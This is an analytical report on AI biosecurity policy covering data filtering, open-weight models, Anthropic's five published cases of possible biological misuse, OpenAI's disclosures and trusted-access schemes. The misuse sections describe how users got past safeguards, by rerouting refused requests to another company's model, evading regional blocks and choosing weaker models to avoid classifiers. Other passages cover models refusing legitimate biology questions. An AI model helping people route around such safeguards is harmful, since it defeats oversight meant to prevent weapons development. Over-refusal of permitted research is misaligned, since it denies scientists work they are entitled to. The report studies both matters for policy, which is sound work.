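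Filtering out knowledge of human viruses also makes a model less useful to legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. A developer could relax a classifier for one researcher, but it cannot restore the filtered knowledge for that researcher alone.

### Controlling the most sensitive data

GovAI's objection to filtering assumes that the model has open weights and that the missing data are public. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI* (Bloomfield et al., 2026), published in *Science*, addresses the second condition. It proposes tiered control of biological data, with the strictest rules for the small share that would do most to give a model dangerous abilities. Most biological data would stay open. Restricted datasets are not new to biologists, who already have to apply for access to some human genetic data under rules that protect patients' privacy.

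Filtering training data and restricting access to sensitive data depend on each other. If the sensitive data are public, someone can use them to undo the filtering. If they are restricted but a company trains an unfiltered model on them and publishes the weights, the model may reveal some of what the restrictions were meant to protect.

Data control works best for results that nobody has published yet. It can't recall the enormous amount of data already in public databases and on private computers, and it would be hard to enforce unless most countries with large research programmes took part. There is no evidence yet on how well a full system would work. Someone would have to judge in advance which measurements are dangerous, and a dataset that looks routine today could become sensitive when better models arrive.

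Restricting data would also give more power to the organisations that hold them. Companies already treat biological data as a commercial asset and build their advantage on closed datasets, which NTI says could concentrate capability. Biosecurity restrictions could strengthen that trend unless university researchers had a fair way to apply for access.

### The case for open weights

All of these measures treat the spread of capability as a problem, but UK AISI lists several good reasons to want models that anyone can download. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so no data go to the developer. It can adapt the model to its own work, and it pays only for the computing. It also has a stable model to build on, because nobody else can change or withdraw its copy.

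A hospital with patient records or a company with an unpublished drug may need to keep its data on site. A scientist who wants to repeat an analysis a year later also needs the same model. When Anthropic switched off its two strongest models in June 2026, people running open-weight models on their own computers were unaffected.

Biologists complain more specifically that closed models refuse ordinary questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a September 2026 post on bede.im, describes asking several models to research a method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The molecular biologist who wrote the question gave the older Claude Opus 5 75% and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 85% each, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents.

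This was one question with one grader, and SecureBio's larger test suggests that such refusals are less common than the post implies. Almost every model answered almost all of the harmless prompts, and the lowest score was 75%. The wrongly refused questions tended to be close to dangerous subjects. This offers little reassurance to people who work on dangerous pathogens to treat or prevent disease, because most of their questions are close to such subjects.

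The cost argument for open models is weaker than its supporters suggest. Mozilla found Chinese open models drastically cheaper to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. CAISI found a more modest difference when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. On BioMysteryBench, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $0.79 per task, against $2.95 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than Kimi and cost only $0.37.

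Privacy, stability and independence are stronger arguments for open models, and they apply to most of biology, but they don't require every model to be open. A laboratory analysing ordinary gene data gets nearly all the benefit from a model that is a year old or knows little about dangerous pathogens. New, broadly capable models are the hard cases, because their developers can't be confident of releasing the useful abilities without the dangerous ones. According to NTI's winter review of the field, safeguards on open models are unlikely to be robust enough to prevent misuse.

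Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so American rules alone would not be enough to govern them. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) points out that China has the world's most sophisticated internet censorship system but is also the leading distributor of AI models that let people get round it permanently. The Chinese government may therefore have its own reasons to care about what people can do with downloaded models.

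Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that the United States and China share an interest in preventing biological misuse of open models. He wants the United States to monitor public and hidden internet forums for people collaborating on dangerous biological models, and to be willing to exchange intelligence about them even with China. Monitoring could recover some of the visibility that developers give up when they publish weights. But it would detect only people who discuss their plans online, which someone working alone with a downloaded model doesn't need to do.

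## What companies see in real use: published cases of biological misuse

Companies that host their own models can search their usage records for signs of misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. To its knowledge, no company had published such evidence about its own platform before.

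These observations come from real use and have no comparison group of similar scientists working without Claude, so they can't measure uplift as a trial does. They do help show who seeks help with sensitive biology and how much of it a company notices.

### The five cases

All five cases involved working scientists who bypassed Anthropic's controls on where people can use Claude. Anthropic withheld the names of their institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

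| Subject | Who the user appeared to be | Claude model | What the classifier blocked | Help that Claude gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Virologists planning work at a military institute | Not named | The whole original request | Later, editing of research documents |
| Bird flu | A researcher with a credible institution | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from the weakest class | Such work on stronger models | Data analysis, study design, editing |
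| Orthopoxviruses (the smallpox and mpox family) | A state-associated disease laboratory | Opus 5 | Nothing | A complete grant application |
| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Not named | Very little | Data and software work |
| Toxins | A researcher in a national public programme | Not named | Very little | Computer design work, progress reports |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and joint pain, sometimes for months. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. They seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. That combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every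 exchange.

The investigators found a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many of the scientists were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. When Claude refused a request, the service sent it to another company's model. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic did not say which model that was or whether it answered. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with government authorities. The operator returned within days and the research continued, with Claude helping to edit the resulting documents.

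The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic says the researcher used its two weakest models because the classifiers on its stronger ones block such work. Small models are also cheaper, so the classifiers may not be the whole reason. Anthropic describes the help as mainly clerical, but this seems to understate it, because its own account includes study design and advice on which experiments to put first. Its claim that these two models can't do biology at an expert level is better supported. The plan was at a very early stage, although the research group probably had the virus.

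A reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft the entire orthopoxvirus application, from the central hypothesis to the contingency plans, in about an hour. The application was for a laboratory with high-containment facilities. The classifier did not block the work because the application focused on weakening a virus. Anthropic thinks the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to strengthen one. Claude probably saved the customer a good deal of writing time, but the application does not show whether Claude made the laboratory better at experiments.

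The venom and toxin researchers described largely medical aims, such as new painkillers. The classifier hardly interfered with either researcher's work. Anthropic says it designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so this was intended. The toxin researcher also had Claude help write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep some proteins' identities vague. Anthropic banned these accounts in May for breaking its rules on where Claude can be used. The same work done from a permitted country would not have broken those rules.

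Claude gave at least some help in every case, and in most of them Anthropic closed accounts only afterward. Press coverage gave the impression that Anthropic had blocked all of these users before Claude helped them. The headline of Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, is misleading, though the article does explain that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

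Some retellings also make the research sound worse than Anthropic's account does. Gounder describes the orthopoxvirus project as an attempt to help the viruses evade immune defences, but Anthropic describes it as a study of how they already do so, with an explicit focus on weakening the viruses.

### A weapons programme or ordinary science?

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the published facts can't establish whether or how the research was related to a state weapons programme. The pathogens already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health, so he does not find research on them suspicious. A military institute's involvement doesn't imply an offensive purpose either, since the American military also pays for research on infectious diseases that might affect its troops. Before judging, Koblentz would look at the researcher's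 publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme.

His point about circulating diseases fits the virus research better than the work on venoms. But the rest of his objection applies to all five cases, and Anthropic's published account contains very little of the information he asks for.

The scientists hid where they were, which may seem the strongest reason to suspect them. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but says it could equally come from scientists who want the best available tools for their careers. Another specialist, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European counterparts.

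Simple probability supports them. A clue changes the odds that someone works on weapons according to this rule:

**odds after the clue = odds before × (share of weapons researchers who show it ÷ share of other researchers who show it).**

Everyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to get around the block, whether or not they work on weapons, so doing so doesn't change the odds that a user works on them. The toxin researcher's request for vague wording is better evidence, because most scientists presumably don't make one. Suppose that 1 in 100 such researchers works on weapons, and that those who do are five times as likely to ask for vagueness (both numbers are invented). The request would then raise the odds that the researcher works on weapons from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of about 5%. That would justify a closer look, but ordinary confidentiality would still be a much more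 likely explanation.

The answer also depends heavily on the starting odds, which vary by country. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who read the report before its release, told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. That description goes beyond what Anthropic says it knows. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said of the chikungunya case that Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant the research for a weapon, but that gain-of-function work at a military institution was concerning.

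Anthropic answers the argument that these people look like ordinary scientists by pointing to the Soviet Union's Biopreparat. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work, because nobody had told them the programme's real purpose. A scientist using Claude might be just as sincere and just as mistaken. That possibility is real, but it isn't evidence against any particular scientist, because researchers with no connection to weapons look sincere too. It is a good reason to seek evidence from outside the chat.

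Anthropic also concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and so cannot allow all the benefit while preventing all the harm. The cases support this, since even human investigators who could see account details, institutional links and sometimes weeks of messages couldn't tell what the research was for. Anthropic prefers trusted access, which gives sensitive capabilities only to vetted users. Vetting can establish who someone is and where they work, but Anthropic already knew roughly that much in the chikungunya case and remained unsure of the research's purpose.

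*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that scientists linked to "state actors of concern" are doing significant dual-use research and routinely evade the company's controls, but not as evidence of an imminent biological threat. That claim is narrower than much of the reaction to it, and the published facts support it if Anthropic has reported them accurately.

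### How Anthropic found and chose its cases

Anthropic says the cases in its report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. The five biological ones therefore can't be used to estimate how common such work is. Anthropic explains what first drew its attention in only one of them, the chikungunya case, so outsiders also can't judge what kinds of work its methods tend to miss.

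A separate Anthropic search gives a better idea of typical use. It covered 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic did not say how many had that potential, but if "most" means more than half, the number is at most about 17.

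The sweep covered a defined period and group of users, so it is a better guide to what is normal than the five cases. But it included only activity that Anthropic could see and connect to such institutions. It also had no comparison with universities in permitted countries, where scientists study many of the same diseases. A similar sweep there might find the same mixture, and then the proportion of dual-use work would not be evidence about hostile states.

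None of the biological cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The stricter safeguards may have worked, fewer people may have had access, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. The number of recorded cases depends on both how much misuse occurs and how much of it the company detects. If 100 people misuse a model and the company detects 5% of them, it records five cases. If misuse then falls by half while better monitoring raises detection to 20%, it records ten, twice as many despite the drop in misuse.

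Nobody outside Anthropic has published a check of the underlying records. Weber and Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, read the report before publication, but reading it is not the same as examining the conversations. The National (2026) quotes a user of the social network X who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable claims without asking meaningful questions. The complaint is fair with regard to verification. Anthropic also could benefit from the report, which presents its safeguards as robust in the areas they cover and its models as desirable enough that foreign scientists go to some trouble to access them.

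However, Anthropic admits several things that a company writing purely to promote itself would probably have left out. A banned operator returned within days, Opus 5 wrote an entire sensitive application, and Anthropic's classifier let most of the toxin work through. These admissions make it less likely that the account was invented or heavily polished, though Anthropic could still have misinterpreted the research.

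That interpretation is hard to check mainly because Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and their laboratories. Anthropic says that naming them could expose them to harm, and since it doesn't accuse them of anything, publishing their names would be hard to defend. But without names, independent specialists can't look up the publications and funding that Koblentz would want to see. Anthropic could let a few outside experts examine the records in confidence and publish their conclusions. It shared its chikungunya findings with government authorities, who may be able to do some of this checking, but readers can't tell whether they have.

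Anthropic also chose whether to publish at all. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for catching and disclosing the attempts, but wrote on LinkedIn that the bad news was that "those efforts were voluntary", Gounder reports. The American congressman Greg Casar similarly complained to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, about "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". Because disclosure is voluntary, another company's silence doesn't show whether it found nothing, looked less carefully, or decided not to publish.

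### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

The most detailed public information about biological misuse of ChatGPT came from a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which Pearl (2026) summarises for Gizmodo in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. The Journal reported, citing current and former employees of AI companies among others, that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter.

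OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It says it refers such conversations to law enforcement when it considers them a credible, real-world danger. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that the company had no legal duty to report them. The Journal reports that executives had also told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, because frequent refusals would block health researchers. OpenAI says that it trains its models to decline harmful requests and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to get dangerous biological information.

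These users look very different from Anthropic's. Some of the answers they got were simple enough for a high-school biology student to follow, while Anthropic's five cases all involved working scientists. Each set of cases reflects what somebody chose to look for and make public. That limits how far OpenAI's records support the view that AI spreads capability to untrained people, and how far Anthropic's support the view that it mostly helps those who are already skilled. Anthropic picked unusual cases, many with links to states. The Journal's sources described people who asked openly, and Anthropic considers open malice a sign of low sophistication.

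Neither set of cases shows that anyone built a weapon with a model's help. Hundreds of people asked ChatGPT a dangerous question, but some were probably curious, testing the system or writing fiction. In Active Site's laboratory trial, people with access to good models mostly failed at the practical work, so an accurate answer is far from enough to make a virus. The trial did not test poisons, which were the subject of most of the dangerous questions to ChatGPT.

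The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed more than 100 national-security specialists in September. Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main threat as AI lowering the barriers for less skilled people and states. The published records of misuse neither confirm nor refute this view, since they contain no example of an unskilled person who got as far as laboratory work.

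OpenAI regularly publishes accounts of other kinds of misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) covers hacking, scams and covert influence campaigns. Two shorter accounts followed in the summer of 2026. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted a fake think tank. Anthropic mentions Google's published tracker of attempts to distil its models, but distillation is a different problem from biological misuse.

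According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in that quarter but gave no baseline for comparison. The total alone doesn't show how many cases involved biology or whether the rate is rising. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in 2027. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page already counts its reports about child exploitation, with 126,597 in the first half of 2026. Regular figures for biology, divided into reviews, bans and referrals, would let outsiders follow trends without learning anyone's name.

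Companies also face a difficult decision about when to tell the police, especially when a user's questions are dual-use. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account for violating its usage policy but did not refer the user to the police. About eight months later, Canadian police alleged that the account's owner had killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). A company that reported every alarming conversation would send the police a large number of harmless people, so the right decision is less obvious in advance than in hindsight. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to recognise when talk of violence starts to move towards threats.

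### What governments can't see

Anthropic argues that AI companies will keep learning things about real threats that even governments and international organisations don't know. The toxin researcher's progress reports are its best example. When scientists use Claude for routine paperwork, they reveal what a national programme is working on and what it prefers to keep vague.

OpenAI has seen the same thing outside biology. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a user who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused, but the same user had it edit status reports, which suggested to OpenAI that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead with the campaign without the model's help.

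Governments can ask a company for such records, and OpenAI lists 146 government requests for user content in the first half of 2026. But governments usually need to know whom to ask about, and a health ministry or intelligence agency that has never heard of a laboratory would have no reason to request its conversations. Anthropic's argument is convincing on this point. This is the clearest way in which hosted models give more people access while leaving the view of how they use it to a few companies.

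Still, each company sees only how people use its own models. The chikungunya virologists took their refused requests to a competitor, so Anthropic could see what they asked but not what they learned. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it was increasingly finding people who appeared to use several companies' models for one purpose. Companies can fill some of these gaps by comparing findings through the Frontier Model Forum.

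Banning an account also has little effect on work that has already left the company's servers. Anthropic's September report describes a surveillance system in Mali that a consultant built with Claude's help. The system ran on local models, so closing the account did not affect it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

### Monitoring and privacy

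Companies can only investigate conversations they have stored. Anthropic lists real-time classifiers and offline monitoring as separate safeguards in its risk report. Offline monitoring examines stored conversations after the exchange and can connect messages that look harmless individually.

Some business customers with confidential data have "zero data retention" accounts, meaning the provider doesn't keep the content of their exchanges. In the chikungunya case, the service that gave virologists access to Claude relied on such an arrangement. Anthropic says the blocked request would normally have gone through that service, so its investigators might easily have had much less evidence. After the bans, the service's users kept reaching Claude through partner companies with the same arrangement.

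Anthropic concludes that providing sensitive biological capabilities safely will require retaining some data and checking accounts and institutions. Its cases are good evidence that investigators need records, but they don't show how long a company should keep them or for how many customers. The burden falls mostly on people who have done nothing wrong.

Stored conversations can hold medical details, trade secrets and unpublished ideas. They are valuable to thieves, and any government with the right legal order can obtain them. Anthropic's findings about distillation show how much sensitive material passes through these systems. In the five cases, for example, Anthropic's staff read scientists' grant applications and progress reports, then described them publicly in general terms. The company had reasons for doing so, but a biologist with a promising idea might now hesitate to show it to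 Claude.

One compromise would be to store only the conversations that a classifier flags. This would have preserved the original chikungunya request but little or none of the orthopoxvirus, venom and toxin work, which the classifier mostly let through and which Anthropic considers the harder problem. Another compromise would be to require retention only for the most capable biology models and leave ordinary business accounts alone. This would affect fewer people, but it would not have covered the bird flu researcher, who used two of Anthropic's weakest models for weeks.

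Stricter retention could also reduce what companies see. A laboratory that refuses to let an American company store its work can switch to an open-weight model. Those who switch would include hospitals and drug companies protecting their data, but also the users Anthropic most wants to watch.

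## Restricted access: companies deciding who may use the strongest biology models

When a company can't tell from a conversation what a scientist intends, it can check who the scientist is. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this through trusted-access schemes for biology. OpenAI vets organisations and then gives them a specialised model. Anthropic sells its Fable models to everyone but blocks most professional biology on them. It lets approved scientists use its strongest models with looser limits.

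### How OpenAI vets users of GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. At first only business customers in the United States could qualify, and the early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules that prevent misuse, and keep the model on secure systems that only approved staff can use.

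OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for that first release, made the second condition more specific. An organisation needed a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person accountable for safety. The person submitting the form also had to pass a government ID check.

In September, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the current process:

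1. Someone with authority to represent the organisation verifies its identity and describes the research and intended use.
2. OpenAI reviews the application and decides which of two tiers, Discovery or Research, the organisation qualifies for.
3. A verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and the price, and authorises activation.
4. The organisation chooses which of its staff may use the model.

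The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for "frontier biological work" and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. Organisations need another review to move from Discovery to Research. In both tiers, staff may use the model only for internal work, so a company cannot build it into a product for its own customers.

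OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, even though Research has the stronger models. It presumably relies on the extra vetting of Research users, but vetting is better at catching an impostor than a trusted employee with a grievance. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher linked to the 2001 anthrax letters, might well have passed. OpenAI should at least have records to investigate in most cases, because approved users do not automatically get zero data retention.

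A separate scheme covers biology on OpenAI's ordinary models. The contract in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits customers to the kinds of research described in their approved application and requires them to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund "in its sole discretion". This lets it act quickly if someone steals an account, but a laboratory halfway through a project has little protection if OpenAI suspends it by mistake.

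### Giving defenders a head start

In May 2026, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives selected teams free use of GPT-Rosalind to build defences against disease. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names the first partners in this effort, some of which got access through a parallel route for governments and their allies:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity is developing software that screens DNA orders by what a sequence would do.
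- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using AI to help design and test possible treatments for new biological threats.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to add the model to a system for engineering proteins, partly to study emerging threats.
- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which works to speed up vaccine development, got access for work that includes the Ebola outbreak then under way.

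A classifier might block some of this work if a stranger asked for it, since studying a new threat can look much like creating one. OpenAI therefore relies heavily on knowing which institution is applying. Its June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, also rules out dangerous gain-of-function research, as the US government defines it, for all applicants.

The plan is meant to let trusted partners build defences before "less responsible actors" can use similar capabilities for harm. How much a head start helps depends on the project. A screening company could finish a useful program in the four months or so before open-weight models catch up, and keep running it afterwards. A vaccine still has to go through human trials and manufacturing, so designing it a few months earlier helps less. OpenAI acknowledges that progress depends on laboratories and factories as well as models.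 It promises to measure the defensive benefits and the risk of misuse, but the plan sets no numerical target that would let outsiders judge whether defenders are gaining more than attackers.

### Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detects restricted biology, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which is weaker in that subject. Anthropic expected many false alarms but chose a very broad classifier because developing a more precise one first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

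In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported that Fable 5 passed biology questions to the weaker model about 85% less often. Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still passes on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

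The 85% reduction may not have helped researchers at all. If, for example, 85 of every 100 blocked questions came from people asking about blood tests or homework and 15 came from professional biologists, unblocking all of the first group and none of the second would produce the same figure. Anthropic also doesn't report how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell whether safety suffered.

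Beneficial biology research is hard to separate from dangerous research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. One of Anthropic's five published cases also concerned animal venoms.

The classifier checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a scientist can trigger it without typing anything about a restricted subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that customers pay for some biology requests even when the classifier blocks them before Fable answers. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on Anthropic's safeguards, but scientists whose harmless questions trigger the classifier also pay it.

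Biologists who need more access can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards. The newest of these, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. It has the same underlying model and price as Fable 5.2, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in TrustList's software directory. Anthropic's permission could therefore be the only difference between an approved biologist's access and a refused one's.

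The programme has grown slowly. In August, Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists, but kept biologists and chemists on its Opus models. It was working with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models and had enrolled only the first participants. Projects that won Anthropic's rare-disease grants could also receive exemptions from its biology classifiers.

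### Google's tools and the NTI framework

Google DeepMind's best-known access restrictions apply to specialised tools. In November 2024 it published the code for AlphaFold 3 and let academics apply for the weights for non-commercial use, but it kept full discretion over who received them. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, gives outsiders no access to its latest models. Teran (2026) notes in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a spring review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), that such secrecy may prevent some misuse but also makes it harder for outsiders to know what the models can do.

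In January 2026, Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello, writing for NTI, proposed a more systematic approach that would sort biological AI tools into four levels of risk and match the checks on users to the level. A program that predicts which proteins interact would be very low risk and might need no checks. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and on laboratory data confirming what the genes do would be high risk. Its users might have to document each project and work under their institution's supervision.

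Most tools would stay open. The checks on the rest would also depend on whether the developer hosts the tool or releases its weights. A developer keeps control of a tool it hosts, so hosting could let it admit more people at lower risk.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, praises the framework but doubts that university researchers will adopt it. Universities promote researchers for publishing papers and open code, and few promotion committees would credit a tool that people have to apply to use. The researcher would also have to pay to host it for years. These obstacles are serious because universities develop many of these tools and don't have an AI company's income.

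General-purpose models are harder to fit into the framework because the same model can explain a blood test and help plan work on a dangerous pathogen. If a model's most dangerous ability determined its access level, a patient asking about a blood test would need the same approval as a virologist. Anthropic's classifier deals with this by sorting requests instead of models. OpenAI's two Rosalind tiers are closer to NTI's idea, because organisations go through another review before they get the more capable model.

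### Refused work, delays and who is left out

The companies admit that their safeguards obstruct legitimate research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which describes an earlier scheme, acknowledges "high friction" for some scientists. Teran's interviews with specialists also suggest that safeguards often restrict well-meaning use. But in describing their access schemes, OpenAI and Anthropic do not say how many applicants they refuse or how long applicants usually wait, so the total burden on researchers is unknown.

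Even accurate vetting can turn away many more honest people than dangerous ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 10 of them intend harm (all numbers here are invented). A check that refuses 90% of the dangerous applicants and 5% of the others would turn away nine dangerous people and about 500 honest ones. That might be worth it to prevent an epidemic, but it is much harder to justify if the nine can download a similar open-weight model a few months later.

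Organisations outside the United States waited 148 days after GPT-Rosalind's launch before it opened worldwide. That is longer than the average lag of open-weight models, but GPT-Rosalind is a specialised product, so a comparable open model may not have existed.

How much scientists lose without access also depends on how much better the restricted model is. At launch, GPT-Rosalind beat OpenAI's general GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills, so scientists without it would probably have lost little on the other five. Scientists who predict what RNA sequences do would have lost more, because in a harder test with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, the model's best attempts at this ranked above 95% of the human experts' scores.

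Small laboratories have trouble meeting the conditions for access. OpenAI's examples of suitable controls for its ordinary models include regular reviews of who has access and "separation of duties", meaning that no one person controls a sensitive process alone. A drug company already has staff for this, but in a laboratory of four people the named safety lead may also be the heaviest user.

Access also depends on location. OpenAI's special plan for academic laboratories is only for those at American universities, and a university elsewhere needs a business agreement. Rosalind Biodefense accepts applicants from around the world, but the grant directory Kindora lists it as covering only countries where OpenAI offers its API. OpenAI's broader scheme for academics, which provides ChatGPT but not GPT-Rosalind, also requires an eligible institution in a supported country. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for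 Academic Researchers* limits applications to faculty and postdoctoral researchers with recent publications, excluding doctoral students.

This could weaken the defence that trusted access is supposed to strengthen. CEPI can use GPT-Rosalind against Ebola, but a small public laboratory near an outbreak might not meet the conditions, even though it could be the first to receive patient samples. Country-based rules are most effective at excluding people who obey them, and the scientists in Anthropic's five published cases got round its regional blocks.

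### Private companies as gatekeepers

Teran warns that the new life-science products are concentrating advanced biological capability behind company-run access programmes. The companies deciding who gets access also have money at stake. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biology work now extends beyond computers. Anthropic has also bought Coefficient Bio, a drug-discovery start-up, and OpenAI has partnerships with the biotechnology companies Ginkgo Bioworks and Retro Biosciences.

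A small drug company may therefore have to ask a future competitor for permission to use the best research tool, and explain its plans in the application. There is no public evidence that either company has refused a rival for commercial reasons, but refusals are private, so outsiders would struggle to detect this. A bias toward large customers seems more likely. They bring in more revenue and can more easily meet the security conditions, so they would have an advantage even if everyone acted in good faith.

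The companies' own conduct gives further grounds for outside checks. In August, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported an 11-month gap in Anthropic's protections, based on the company's own risk report. The 133 million figure counts exchanges, not attempts at misuse. Still, Anthropic had failed to apply its filters to its own contractors, though it was asking scientists to accept strict limits.

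Scientists may not know that a limit exists. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it restricted the model's help with developing advanced AI without showing users when this happened. Fortune reported that the company apologised after AI researchers complained, and agreed to make the restriction visible. This did not involve biology, where users see a notice when the model switches. But a scientist who unknowingly receives a weaker answer might blame the experiment, and would have no reason to complain to the company.

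The companies' best reply is that no public body does this vetting. If they stopped, they would have to offer the full capability to everyone or to nobody. They also hold the usage records and can close an account within minutes, which a government office probably could not. Anthropic's work with the US government may eventually move some responsibility to officials, but this would not necessarily be fairer, as the Commerce Department's abrupt order to the company in June showed.

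The reply justifies companies in vetting people now, but not in withholding their reasons or letting nobody check their decisions. Governments already do better than that when they license access to dangerous organisms.

### How licences for dangerous organisms compare

Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory that wants to keep certain dangerous organisms or toxins must register with the government. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and inspectors visit the site. The law lists grounds for refusing someone, such as certain criminal convictions, and anyone refused can appeal.

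| | US licence for dangerous organisms | OpenAI's trusted access |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Government agencies | OpenAI |
| What approval covers | Keeping and using listed organisms and toxins | Using particular AI models |
| Grounds for refusal | Partly fixed in law | Broad principles and OpenAI's judgement |
| After a refusal | A formal right of appeal | Instructions in the decision notice, or customer support |
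| Outside checks | Government inspections | None promised in the published terms |

Copying the licence directly would not work well. Inspectors can compare a freezer's contents with a list, but a model's answer can help with many organisms, including some that nobody has listed. A licence also takes time, while AI companies release new models every few weeks or months. And even under licensing, a person with lawful access can still misuse it.

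AI companies could still accept an existing licence to work with dangerous organisms as evidence that a laboratory has passed serious checks. This would save time for the people most likely to ask alarming questions for good reasons. It would not help most biologists, such as those who design proteins on a computer, because they have never needed such a licence. Requiring one would exclude far more people than the present schemes do.

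### Making access decisions accountable

Published criteria would have to be specific enough for applicants to predict whether they would get access. OpenAI asks for "clear public benefit", but a company developing a pesticide could not tell from those words whether it qualifies. Worked examples of approved and refused projects would help. Regular figures on applications, refusals and waiting times, by country and type of institution, would also help, because they would show whether small or foreign laboratories are refused more often or wait longer.

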